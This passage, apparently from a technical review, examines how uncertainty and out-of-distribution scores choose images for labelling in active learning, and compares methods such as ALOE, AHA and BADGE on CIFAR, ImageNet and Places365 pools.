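The score compares one image, with a guessed label, to the labelled set after training, whereas the quantity in the bound compares two sets of labelled images throughout training. The bound also applies to a special form of gradient descent and assumes that the training images are drawn at random, but here they are chosen by score.

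Khosravani and Zilles select images with a large discrepancy, even though the bound is lower when the discrepancy is small. They reason that such images are under-represented in the labelled set, and that labelling them may reduce the mismatch after retraining. They don't claim that optimising the term is guaranteed to lower a deep network's test error.

One experiment tested whether the score responds to unfamiliar images by computing the discrepancy for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 images of house numbers, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. The discrepancy tended to be larger for the house numbers. In labelling experiments, the score performed about as well as BADGE overall.

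Gradient discrepancy assigns each image a score separately, so Khosravani and Zilles suggest also comparing the angles between the gradients of the selected images, which would make the method more like BADGE.

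## Which kind of uncertainty each score responds to

The table below has six rows for the five scores because gradient norm has two versions. The last column shows which point people would label first under each score.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (lowest first) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | B |
| Predicted-label gradient norm (highest first) | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.07 | almost 0 | B |
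| Gradient projection (highest first) | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 0.001 | almost 0 | B |
| Energy (highest first) | −4.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −12.0 | C |
| Uniform-target gradient norm (lowest first) | 2.65 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 8.0 | C |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance (highest first) | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 16 | D |

Margin depends only on the two largest probabilities and selects B, where they are equal. The predicted-label gradient norm and gradient projection also select B, because it has the only long gradient in this pool. Energy depends on the size of the logits and selects C, whose logits are all close to zero. The uniform-target gradient norm also selects C, because its short feature vector and nearly equal probabilities give it the smallest norm. Mahalanobis distance depends on where h lies relative to the class means and selects D, which is the furthest from all of them.

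B is ambiguous by construction and D is unfamiliar, so in this example margin, predicted-label gradient norm and gradient projection respond to ambiguity, and Mahalanobis distance responds to unfamiliarity. Energy and the uniform-target norm fit neither description. The density of the three classes is almost the same at C as at B, so C is hardly more unfamiliar than B. C stands out only because its features give almost no evidence for any class.

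An image can also be ambiguous and unfamiliar at once. A fifth point, E, at (3, 5.2), lies in the same direction from the origin as B but six times as far out. Classes 1 and 2 still tie there, so E's margin is zero, the same as B's, although E lies far from every class. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 28, more than D's. Its predicted-label norm is 4.2, six times B's, because the gradient grows with the length of h. E's energy is −6.7 and its uniform-target norm is 5.5, so both scores wrongly rank it as more familiar than A, a typical image of class 1.

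### The argument for using OOD scores

The case for labelling the images with the highest OOD scores has three premises:

1. Labels help most where the uncertainty is reducible.
2. Unfamiliar images carry reducible uncertainty.
3. OOD scores measure unfamiliarity.

If all three held, a better detector would always choose better images to label. Each has exceptions, and which ones matter most depends on the kind of pool.

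### Reducible uncertainty and useful labels

A common way to measure reducible uncertainty is to train several classifiers and see how much they disagree. Suppose two classifiers fit the labelled images equally well, but one gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each classifier's own entropy is only 0.33. The difference, 0.37, is the average information a label would provide about which classifier is right. If both classifiers give 0.5 because the image is ambiguous, the average has the same entropy but the difference is zero. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) selects the images with the largest difference. The margin of the average prediction is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

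Mukhoti and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters with a pool of 1,000 ordinary handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five per round, up to 300. They chose images for one network by softmax entropy and for another by feature density. For feature density, they fitted a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors and labelled the images where the combined density was lowest. This method is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, but each class has its own covariance. Feature density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while entropy never got above about 50%. BALD's measure, computed from three networks, also did well.

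With only ordinary digits in the pool, the gap was smaller, with feature density needing 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy and entropy needing 245. These results support choosing unfamiliar images over ambiguous ones, but a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one is extreme, and the comparison did not include choosing images at random.

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why entropy often does well on standard benchmarks. If few images in a dataset are ambiguous, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from unfamiliarity, so entropy measures unfamiliarity reasonably well. Nearly every image in curated sets such as CIFAR-10 has one clear label, so good results for margin or entropy on these sets may not carry over to a pool full of blurred or mixed images.

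Uncertain images near a border can be worth labelling even when they are familiar, because their uncertainty may be reducible. Suppose, in the test example, that a classifier trained on few labels had wrongly put the border between classes 1 and 2 through the point (1.73, 1). This point would have a margin of zero, so margin would select it. Its true probability of belonging to class 1 is 0.97, so a label would almost certainly show that the border is wrong. The point's Mahalanobis distance would be ordinary, since 59% of class 1's images lie further from the class mean.

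Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the link between reducible uncertainty and useful labels more directly. They define the regret at an image as the current classifier's expected loss minus the loss of the best possible classifier, which is the part of the loss that better training could remove. Regret usually can't be computed because each image has only one label. They therefore used collections in which many people had labelled every image, estimated the true probabilities from those labels, and chose the pool images with the largest regret for labelling.

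Even this ideal score, the true regret, did poorly. On five collections of images, two of them of tree species, choosing images by the regret gave a median accuracy over the labelling rounds 4.0% lower than random choice when the networks trained on one label per image, and 0.2% lower when they trained on the annotators' full distribution of labels. The regret beat random choice by 2.8% to 7.5% on a set of faces whose ages people had guessed, but standard scores such as entropy generally worked better there too. The regret concerns the loss at one image, but the value of a label depends on how much it improves the classifier on all the others. Labelling a strange image may correct the prediction for that image and do little for the rest.

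### When unfamiliar images don't matter

The quantity a labeller would like to maximise is expected error reduction. For a pool image x, it is

(error of the current classifier) − (average error after retraining with x and its label),

where the error is measured over the images the classifier will face, and the average runs over the labels x might have. Paplhám and colleagues point out that an image with a large regret can have an expected error reduction near zero if few test images resemble it. D is an example. Its uncertainty is probably reducible, because no labelled image lies near it, but hardly any image of class 1 lies that far out. Unless the classifier will meet many more images like D, labelling it can correct very few predictions.

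The same problem affects methods that measure information about the network's weights. Kirsch (2024), in *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection*, argues that the weights are only a means of making predictions, and that some information about them doesn't help with any prediction of interest. If a model can keep growing more detailed as data arrive, a learner could keep gaining information about the parameters forever without improving on the inputs that matter, and BALD's score would include all of that information. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that BALD tends to select data of limited relevance because it doesn't account for which inputs are likely to occur.

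Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a pool image's label would reveal about the predictions for other images, drawn from those the classifier will face. It gave more accurate classifiers than BALD across a range of datasets and models. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) describes a variant that starts from BALD and subtracts the information that would still be missing after people had labelled a given set of test images. Both methods need a sample of the images the classifier will face. The pool can serve as that sample if it resembles them, but a pool scraped from the internet may not.

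None of the five scores uses examples showing which unfamiliar images are relevant. Gradient projection comes closest because its direction depends on the pool, but a common kind of irrelevant image can set that direction as easily as a common kind of useful one. Zong and Huang argue that when a pool contains irrelevant classes, the most unfamiliar images are likely to belong to them. They add that ambiguity between known classes means little for an image that belongs to none of them, so a small margin is a poor reason to label it. Methods for such pools therefore usually look for familiar images first. If the aim is to discover new classes, however, the unfamiliar images are the ones to label.

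### Whether OOD scores measure unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores from a classifier trained only on known classes cannot reliably detect unfamiliar images. Feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Scores based on logits or probabilities measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to assign. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

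The features may lack the information needed to distinguish new images from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that a network which keeps only the information needed for its labels will discard information about the domain its training images share. For example, a network trained to classify diseases from X-rays doesn't need to represent the fact that an image is an X-ray, so it may discard that information and fail to notice when a photograph isn't one.

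To measure how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. The classifier's remaining error estimates what any score based on those features would miss. For the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was still over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. Actual scores did much worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When they used the OOD images to pick the most useful directions for Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but the directions chosen for one OOD set often made detection worse on another.

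Scores based on probabilities have a different weakness, because familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so an uncertain prediction is appropriate for them. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks also make confident mistakes. Across 14 networks, scores such as energy, entropy and the largest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of over 60%, and on pictures of stripes they did no better than chance.

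Disagreement between classifiers also becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar images as the number of in-distribution (ID) images grows, because the plausible classifiers converge and disagree less even on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting other classes as its training set grew. In a labelling loop, this decline is partly desirable, because uncertainty about the known classes should fall as people label more images of them. But a loop that relies on disagreement may become worse at discovering new classes in later rounds.

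Responses to the critique have mostly added to it. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they did not disagree systematically more about images of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement also rose with ambiguity, so the two were hard to separate. The measured disagreement among M networks can't exceed ln M, or about 1.6 for five networks, so images with very different degrees of unfamiliarity can have similar values. They propose treating the probability of the image itself as a third kind of uncertainty and multiplying it by the probability of the label. They acknowledge that densities of images are hard to learn and that the product doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. The second problem is a serious drawback for choosing which images to label.

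*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) showed that some apparent failures of OOD detection come from the benchmark. One benchmark of scanned documents used memos as the OOD class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's set of familiar examples included them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing. It rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. The same error can occur in a labelling loop if its list of known classes is out of date.

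Balachandran's corrected tests also suggest that labelling may help. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors that used only ID data did worse. The information needed to separate them was often present, and it might take only a few labels for unfamiliar images to find it, which a labelling loop would provide. But Li and colleagues' results suggest a limit. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unfamiliar" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known porcupines more than the unfamiliar examples.

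The critique is also less damaging for labelling than for detection, because a labeller needs only the top of the ranking. Suppose a pool holds 9,000 images of known classes and 1,000 of new ones, and a score has an FPR95 of 60%. The threshold that accepts 95% of known images flags 450 known images and 400 new ones, so 47% of the flagged images belong to new classes, compared with 10% for random choice. A score that detects poorly can therefore still select a useful batch, if the 400 new images come from many classes rather than a few.

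### How much the network matters

Mukhoti and colleagues show that whether a density score measures unfamiliarity can depend on the network's features. They trained three networks on digits, including ambiguous ones, and compared the feature density of digits with that of clothing pictures. The densities overlapped in two ordinary networks but not in the third. Feature density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones in any of the networks, and a measure of unfamiliarity should not separate them, because the training data included both.

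The overlap arises when a network maps unfamiliar images to the same region of feature space as familiar ones, an effect known as feature collapse. To prevent it, the distance between two images' feature vectors must stay in proportion to the distance between the images:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ |h₁ − h₂| ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂),

where d is a distance between images and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different images apart. The upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from moving its features a long way. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input.

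For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave feature density an AUROC of 97.9% on house numbers and 91.3% on CIFAR-100 images. Energy had 94.6% and 88.9% in a network without spectral normalisation. Both scores did much worse when the OOD images were ones that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. With a ResNet-50, feature density had an AUROC of 59.4%, against 53.9% for energy. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the figures were 51.7% and 51.2%, barely better than guessing. A distance-based score may therefore fail in a labelling loop because of the network, even if the score is well chosen.

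### Detection by type of shift

Paplhám and colleagues give the best possible detector for any set of OOD images. It ranks each image by the ratio

(density of OOD images at x) / (density of ID images at x).

The likelihood ratio between the OOD and ID distributions catches at least as many OOD images as any other score at the same false-alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This ratio depends on the OOD distribution, so no score that uses only ID data can be the best for every OOD distribution.

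In the test example, energy and Mahalanobis distance each match the best detector for a different kind of OOD image. Suppose the OOD feature vectors scatter around the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Their log density is −|h|²/2 − 1.84, and the ID log density is −E(h) − |h|²/2 − 4.94. Subtracting one from the other cancels the squared length and leaves

E(h) + 3.10,

so ranking by energy is exactly optimal, and the order is C, B, A, D. Now suppose the OOD feature vectors have a standard deviation of 5. The ratios for A, B, C and D are then 0.11, 0.26, 0.29 and 174, which gives the order D, C, B, A, the same as Mahalanobis distance. Energy is the better detector when unfamiliar images have short feature vectors, and Mahalanobis distance is better when they are spread widely.

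Bai and colleagues found a similar reversal with real images. They applied several detectors to one network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Scene photographs (LSUN-C) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 48.5 | 30.8 | 59.3 |
| Energy | 35.6 | 8.3 | 52.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12.9 | 39.2 | 15.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28.9 | 28.1 | 39.5 |
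| ViM (features and logits combined) | 22.0 | 5.9 | 29.4 |

Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted about a third as many house numbers as energy did, but nearly five times as many scene photographs. This may be because the scene photographs produced weak features and the other two sets unusual ones, as the test example suggests, but Bai and colleagues did not test this. ViM, which combines both kinds of evidence, was never the worst, but Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for it on ImageNet networks, so combining scores is not a dependable remedy. A table like this one is not a safe basis for picking a detector, because nobody knows before labelling starts which kind of unfamiliar image the pool holds.

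All three sets in the table are new-class shifts. Changes in appearance are harder to interpret, because image networks are meant to give the same prediction when lighting, position or noise changes. Li and colleagues point out that using those predictions to detect such changes works against that design. Bai and colleagues' network was not fully robust to noise, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% on CIFAR-10 to 75.1% on noisy versions of the images. Noisy images were therefore worth labelling, even though they belonged to known classes.

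Gradient projection responded to both kinds of shift. In a pool of 40% ordinary images, 50% noisy ones and 10% textures, its 100 highest-scoring images were 57 noisy images and 43 textures. Mukhoti and colleagues report that feature density detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than softmax entropy did. So a high score from either method doesn't show whether an image belongs to a new class.

Detection results are also a weak guide to which method will choose good labels. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods, first by OOD detection and then by active learning on pools of known classes. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the five collections where the true regret did worse than random choice, the median correlation was −0.21. On CIFAR-10, the detection rankings were almost the same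 whether the OOD images were similar to the known classes or very different from them, with a correlation of 0.92, so unstable detection rankings don't explain the weak agreement.

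## Evidence from pools with new classes or changed conditions

A pool can contain classes that nobody has labelled yet, known classes photographed under new conditions, or both. Which labels are most useful depends on what the classifier is for. Xie and colleagues want it to learn every class in the pool, so the first label for a class is especially valuable. Bai and colleagues want it to cope with noisy images of known classes and to reject images that belong to none of its classes.

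### Why the highest scores gather in a few classes

The highest-scoring images tend to come from a few classes because images of the same class have similar features and therefore similar scores. A modest difference between classes' average scores then produces a large difference in how many images of each class rank near the top.

Suppose a pool holds ten new classes of 500 images each, and the scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nine classes have the same average score, and the tenth averages 1.5 higher. Of the 50 highest-scoring images, about 41 come from the tenth class and the remaining nine come from the other nine classes combined. One label is enough to discover the tenth class, so the other 40 help the classifier learn that class but don't reveal any new ones.

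The redundancy arises within a single batch. Once the classifier trains on labeled images from the tenth class, that class's scores should fall in the next round. Smaller batches would therefore reduce the redundancy, but they require more training runs. The risk of redundancy is greatest with large batches, such as those on ImageNet.

### How ALOE spreads the labels

Xie and colleagues' method, ALOE (Active Learning in Open-world Environments), groups the pool into clusters before it uses any OOD score:

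1. Train the classifier on the labelled images and compute the feature vector of every pool image.
2. Group the feature vectors with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that images lie close to their nearest centre. The number of clusters is twice the batch size, or twice the number of known classes if that is larger.
3. Find the threshold below which 95% of the labelled images score. For each cluster, compute the share of images that score above it.
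4. Take the b clusters with the largest shares, where b is the batch size, and label the highest-scoring image in each.

On CIFAR-100, with batches of 50, ALOE starts with 100 clusters and picks one image to label from each of 50 of them. A class with very high scores can't fill the batch unless its images are spread over many clusters. ALOE also compares clusters by the share of unfamiliar images they contain, so a small cluster can rank above a large one. Clustering takes much less time than running the network on the whole pool.

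The threshold is unreliable in the first rounds because, with about 50 labelled images, the two or three highest-scoring ones determine it. The classifier has also trained on these images, so they probably score lower than other images of the same classes. As a result, more than 5% of the known-class images in the pool may exceed the threshold.

Xie and colleagues also tested reverse ALOE, which does the steps in the opposite order. It first keeps only the images that score above the threshold, then groups them into b clusters and labels the highest-scoring image in each. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than ALOE, even with its best combination, energy with the clustering method used in core-set selection. They attribute this to the filter removing many new classes before the clustering can spread the labels.

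The ten-class example shows how this can happen. If the threshold is 1 above the average of the nine lower-scoring classes, 69% of the tenth class passes the filter but only 16% of each of the others. If one of those nine had only 20 images, about three would remain, alongside roughly 345 from the tenth class. Those three would be unlikely to form their own cluster. With ALOE, all 20 images are present when the clusters form. If they form a cluster, about 16% of its images would exceed the threshold, well above the 5% or so expected for a known class.

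### How many classes ALOE finds

Xie and colleagues tested ALOE on three long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. In their versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, class sizes fall exponentially, and the rarest class has about a hundredth as many images as the most common. Places365-LT, a set of 62,500 scene photographs, has between 5 and 4,980 images per class. The first labels cover only the largest classes, three each on CIFAR-100 and Places365-LT. The classifier is CLIP's ViT-B/32 image network with a new final layer.

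The table gives the number of classes with at least one label, averaged over four trials. GALAXY is designed for pools with rare classes and uses balanced sampling to help the classifier learn them.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 250 labels | CIFAR-100, 750 labels | ImageNet, 3,000 labels | ImageNet, 10,000 labels | Places365, 600 labels | Places365, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.8 | 81.8 | 585 | 848 | 188 | 276 |
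| Margin | 66.8 | 94.8 | 640 | 871 | 204 | 288 |
| BADGE | 66.8 | 96.0 | 651 | 915 | 210 | 295 |
| GALAXY | 68.5 | 94.5 | 661 | 989 | 207 | 307 |
| Core-set | 66.3 | 91.0 | 537 | 824 | 221 | 313 |
| ALOE | 73.5 | 96.1 | 789 | 977 | 231 | 304 |

ALOE found the most classes at the smaller budget on every dataset. Its lead was largest on ImageNet, where it found 128 more classes than GALAXY after 3,000 labels. The lead shrank to almost nothing on CIFAR-100 at the larger budgets and disappeared on the other two datasets. Core-set selection was the least consistent method. It found fewer classes than random choice on ImageNet but more than any other method on Places365-LT after 2,000 labels.

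Some methods found fewer classes than random choice. TypiClust and ProbCover, which favour typical images from crowded regions of feature space, found 56.0 and 51.5 classes on CIFAR-100 after 250 labels. After 750 labels they had found 73.3 and 61.8, compared with 81.8 for random choice, probably because rare classes seldom form crowded regions. EOAL, a method for pools in which the new classes are irrelevant, found 53.8 classes after 250 labels.

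The share of new-class images in the pool matters for interpreting these numbers. In the first round, the known classes are the three largest, which hold about 13% of the images in the long-tailed CIFAR-100, so a random batch of 50 contains about 43 images of new classes. An OOD score has little to add at this stage, and the difficulty is covering many different classes. If the 74 most common classes are known, the other 26 hold about 2% of the images, and a random batch contains about one new-class image. A good OOD score could then make a large difference.

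### Finding classes and learning them

Xie and colleagues measure the classifier by its balanced accuracy, the accuracy for each class averaged over all classes. A class without any label counts as zero, so a classifier that knows 73.5 of 100 classes can reach at most 0.735. Dividing the balanced accuracy by the share of classes found gives the average accuracy on those classes. On CIFAR-100, after 250 labels, the results are as follows:

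| Method | Balanced accuracy | Share of classes found | Accuracy on classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.392 | 0.578 | 0.68 |
| Margin | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.67 |
| ALOE | 0.479 | 0.735 | 0.65 |

ALOE's whole advantage came from finding more classes, since its accuracy on the classes it found was slightly lower than the other two methods'. Its accuracy was probably lower because it spread the same 250 labels over more classes, and the additional classes are likely to be rare ones with only a label or two each.

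Searching for new classes stops helping once few are left to find. On ImageNet, ALOE matched the accuracy of random selection with 70% fewer labels, and it led all the other methods up to about 7,000 labels. After 10,000 labels GALAXY was ahead, with a balanced accuracy of 0.631 against ALOE's 0.617. GALAXY had by then found slightly more classes and was slightly more accurate on them. On CIFAR-100, BADGE had overtaken ALOE by 750 labels. When Xie and colleagues raised the batch size on CIFAR-100 to 200 and continued for ten rounds, other methods again did slightly better once most classes had labels. Their claim that ALOE is consistently the best on all datasets therefore holds only for the earlier rounds.

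ALOE still did best on CIFAR-100 when the experiment started with 10, 30 or 50 known classes, but its lead over the next method was smaller than with three known classes.

A labelling team could switch methods once it has found most of the classes, but it doesn't know how many exist. Even after a long run without a new class, many rare ones may remain. Xie and colleagues suggest finding all classes above a certain size, learning them well, then lowering the size limit and repeating, but they didn't test this. It would also require estimating class sizes from labels that weren't chosen at random.

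### The five scores inside ALOE

Xie and colleagues compared all five scores and the largest softmax probability by running ALOE on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with one score at a time. The results appear only as curves in a figure, and the paper discusses only energy, gradient norm and the largest softmax probability, which performed similarly. The main experiments used only energy and gradient norm, which suggests that margin, Mahalanobis distance and gradient projection did no better.

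The comparison is a weak test of the scores because ALOE limits their influence. In the first round, ALOE labels one image from each of 50 clusters, out of 100. Two scores that ranked the clusters in unrelated orders would still agree on 25 of the 50 on average. Within a cluster, the scores may pick different images, but these tend to look alike and often belong to the same class. The score has more influence in later rounds, when there are more than 100 clusters. With 96 known classes, for example, ALOE chooses 50 of 192 clusters.

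The similar results for energy and gradient norm are easy to explain if "gradient norm" means the uniform-target version, which ranks the four test points in the same order as energy. They would be more surprising if it means the predicted-label version.

Xie and colleagues also changed which score ALOE uses. In the first version of the paper, it used energy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and gradient norm on Places365-LT. In the second version, it uses gradient norm throughout, although they still call the detection step energy-based in the abstract of the journal version.

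Of the five scores, only margin was also tested without clustering, by labelling the images with the smallest margins. ALOE's lead over margin, 0.479 to 0.445, therefore reflects both the clustering and the score. Separating the two effects would take two more experiments, one that ranks the whole pool by energy and one that clusters the pool and then picks clusters at random.

### Noisy and foreign images in one pool

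Bai and colleagues test a different use of labels. They train a classifier on 25,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and build a pool that is 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% pictures of textures. In a single round, people label 1,000 images from the pool, assigning each image to one of the ten classes or marking it as foreign.

They then train two things together. The classifier learns from the original images and the newly labelled images of known classes. A separate detector learns to give positive values to ordinary CIFAR-10 images and negative values to the labelled foreign ones. The table compares several ways of choosing the 1,000 images, in percent:

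| Score used to choose | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on ordinary images | FPR95 on textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | 90.3 | 94.3 | 4.9 |
| Margin | 90.3 | 94.6 | 6.4 |
| Entropy | 90.0 | 94.8 | 8.2 |
| Least confidence | 90.2 | 94.7 | 8.4 |
| BADGE | 88.7 | 94.6 | 8.8 |
| Random | 89.2 | 94.8 | 9.5 |
| Energy | 88.8 | 94.8 | 10.9 |

Most of the classifier's improvement on noisy images came from labelling random images. The original classifier was 75.1% accurate. Labelling 1,000 random images raised this to 89.2%, and using the best scores to choose the images added only another 1.1 points. The choice of score mattered more for the detector, where gradient projection roughly halved the FPR95 compared with random choice.

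Although energy is an OOD score, it did worse than random choice on both noisy images and textures. Margin, which was not designed to detect unfamiliar images, matched gradient projection on noisy images and came second on textures. The comparison has no error bars, so the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

With 500 labels chosen by gradient projection, accuracy on noisy images was 90.0% and FPR95 was 7.5%, both better than with 1,000 random labels. With 2,000 labels chosen by gradient projection, accuracy rose to 91.1% and FPR95 fell to 3.6%.

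Bai and colleagues' FPR95 of 4.9% is not comparable with the figures for detectors trained without out-of-distribution images, because they train their detector on labelled textures and test it on other pictures from the same dataset. The result shows how well the chosen textures represent the rest, rather than how well the detector would reject an unfamiliar kind of image. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, using gradient projection each time, and FPR95 was about 0.1% for house numbers and 15.7% for photographs of places. They compared the different scores only on textures.

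They also replaced the noise with blur, fog, snow and other changes in appearance. Accuracy on the changed images ranged from 82.2% for a frosted-glass effect to 94.6% for altered brightness.

### Highest scores or scores near the threshold

Another choice is which part of the ranking to label. Bai and colleagues tried their three options for gradient projection with 100 labels each. The table shows what people found in the images and how well the trained models did:

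| Images chosen | Ordinary | Noisy | Textures | Accuracy on noisy images (%) | FPR95 on textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 | 86.6 | 22.2 |
| Half of each | 25 | 51 | 24 | 85.4 | 36.2 |
| Closest to the threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 | 85.1 | 41.7 |

The images near the threshold had almost the same mix as the pool, which is 40% ordinary, 50% noisy and 10% textures. Choosing them was much like choosing at random, so the detector had only six textures to learn from.

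The images with the highest energy are a less balanced mixture than those with the highest gradient projections. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) used energy to choose the 500 highest-scoring images from a pool with 30% ordinary images, 40% noisy ones and 30% textures. Of these, 413 were textures and only 87 were noisy. The classifier therefore saw few noisy images, and its accuracy on them was 85.4%, compared with 87.6% when people labelled the images closest to the 95% threshold. The detector's FPR95 was only slightly better, at 8.5% against 9.5%, although it had more than twice as many textures to learn from. The textures with the highest energy are probably already the easiest to recognise as foreign, so labelling hundreds of them adds little.

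### Labelling where the score is most often wrong

AHA (Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning) concentrates the labels where images of known classes and foreign images are equally common. Bai, Zhang and Nowak define this point as the score λ for which

(known-class images scoring below λ) − (foreign images scoring below λ)

is largest, where a high score means unfamiliar. A detector that accepts images below λ and rejects those above it makes two kinds of mistake: it accepts foreign images below λ and rejects known-class images above it. The total number of mistakes equals the number of known-class images in the pool minus the difference above. The chosen λ is therefore the threshold with the fewest mistakes, and the images around it are those the detector finds hardest to separate.

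AHA uses half of its labeling budget to search for λ. It keeps a range of scores that very probably contains λ, labels a random image within it, and narrows the range as the labels accumulate. An ordinary binary search would halve the range after each label, but near λ both kinds of image occur at almost every score, so a single label could make it discard the half that contains λ. AHA uses the rest of the budget to label the images closest to the estimated λ, with equal numbers on each side.

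With the same 500 labels, AHA reached 88.8% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 4.7%, better than either of the other two choices. It chose 17 ordinary images, 219 noisy ones and 264 textures. Labelling around the true λ, which is unknown in practice, gave almost the same result (88.9% and 4.8%), so having to search for λ did little harm. AHA's lead over labelling the highest-scoring images shrank as the budget grew, from 5.3 points on noisy images with 100 labels to 0.6 points with 2,000.

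The method depends on the pool containing enough foreign images. If they never outnumber known-class images at any score, the difference that defines λ keeps growing up to the top of the ranking. λ is then the highest score in the pool, and the second half of the budget is used to label the highest-scoring images.

Bai, Zhang and Nowak also compared scores within AHA, using the same pool and the same 1,000 labels as Bai and colleagues. The results for random choice are identical in the two papers, so the others can be set side by side:

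| Score | FPR95, highest scores | FPR95, AHA | Noisy accuracy, highest scores | Noisy accuracy, AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 6.4 | 4.2 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Least confidence | 8.4 | 5.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Entropy | 8.2 | 5.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gradient projection | 4.9 | 5.6 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| Energy | 10.9 | 6.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

Random choice had an FPR95 of 9.5% and an accuracy of 89.2% on noisy images. With AHA, every score, including energy, did better than random choice on both measures.

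Changing which part of the ranking people labelled mattered about as much as changing the score. The gap in FPR95 between the best and worst scores fell from 6.0 points to 2.2, and energy improved the most. Gradient projection became slightly worse, perhaps because its highest-scoring images were already a good mixture of noisy images and textures. Bai, Zhang and Nowak call gradient projection the best score overall for both accuracy on noisy images and FPR95, but margin has the lowest FPR95 in their table. Neither paper tested Mahalanobis distance or gradient norm for choosing images to label.

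*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) deals with images that arrive one at a time during use rather than in a pool. People label the images that look unfamiliar and a random share of the rest, and the method uses these labels to update both the score and its threshold. It aims to wrongly accept no more than 5% of out-of-distribution images.

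## Evidence from pools in which every class is known

When every class in the pool already has labels, labeling more images can't reveal a new class. An unfamiliar image is just an unusual example of a known class, such as a cat seen from behind. Most active-learning experiments use such pools, but few include OOD scores. One older study includes Mahalanobis distance, and energy appears only as part of a combined score.

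### Gradient discrepancy against four baselines

Khosravani and Zilles tested gradient discrepancy, the distance between an example's gradient and the average gradient of the labelled data, on eight datasets. Five contain images (CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, STL-10, house numbers and traffic signs), and the others contain newsgroup posts, recordings of spoken letters and poker hands. For images they used LeNet, a small early network, and the larger ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Each run started with a random batch and added between 100 and 1,000 labels a round. They compared gradient discrepancy with random choice, entropy, core-set selection and BADGE, which draws a varied batch of gradient vectors.

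They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and compared each pair of methods in each round with a paired t-test, which checks whether the gap in accuracy is large relative to how much it varies between seeds. Five methods make ten pairs, and some would differ by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. A method that beat another in two of an experiment's eight rounds scored a quarter of a win, so long experiments counted no more than short ones.

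Gradient discrepancy and BADGE lost least often, followed by core-set selection, then entropy and random choice. BADGE did particularly well in the early rounds, while gradient discrepancy was stronger in the late ones. The gaps in accuracy were often small, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 all five methods were close at most budgets. Core-set selection was the least stable and was consistently weaker than the others on house numbers with LeNet.

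With only five seeds, the corrected test misses many real differences. If just one of the ten pairs differs, its p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant, which requires an average gap about 2.5 times the gap's standard deviation across seeds. Many pairs that count as ties may therefore differ slightly, and the similar records of BADGE and gradient discrepancy don't prove that the two are equally good.

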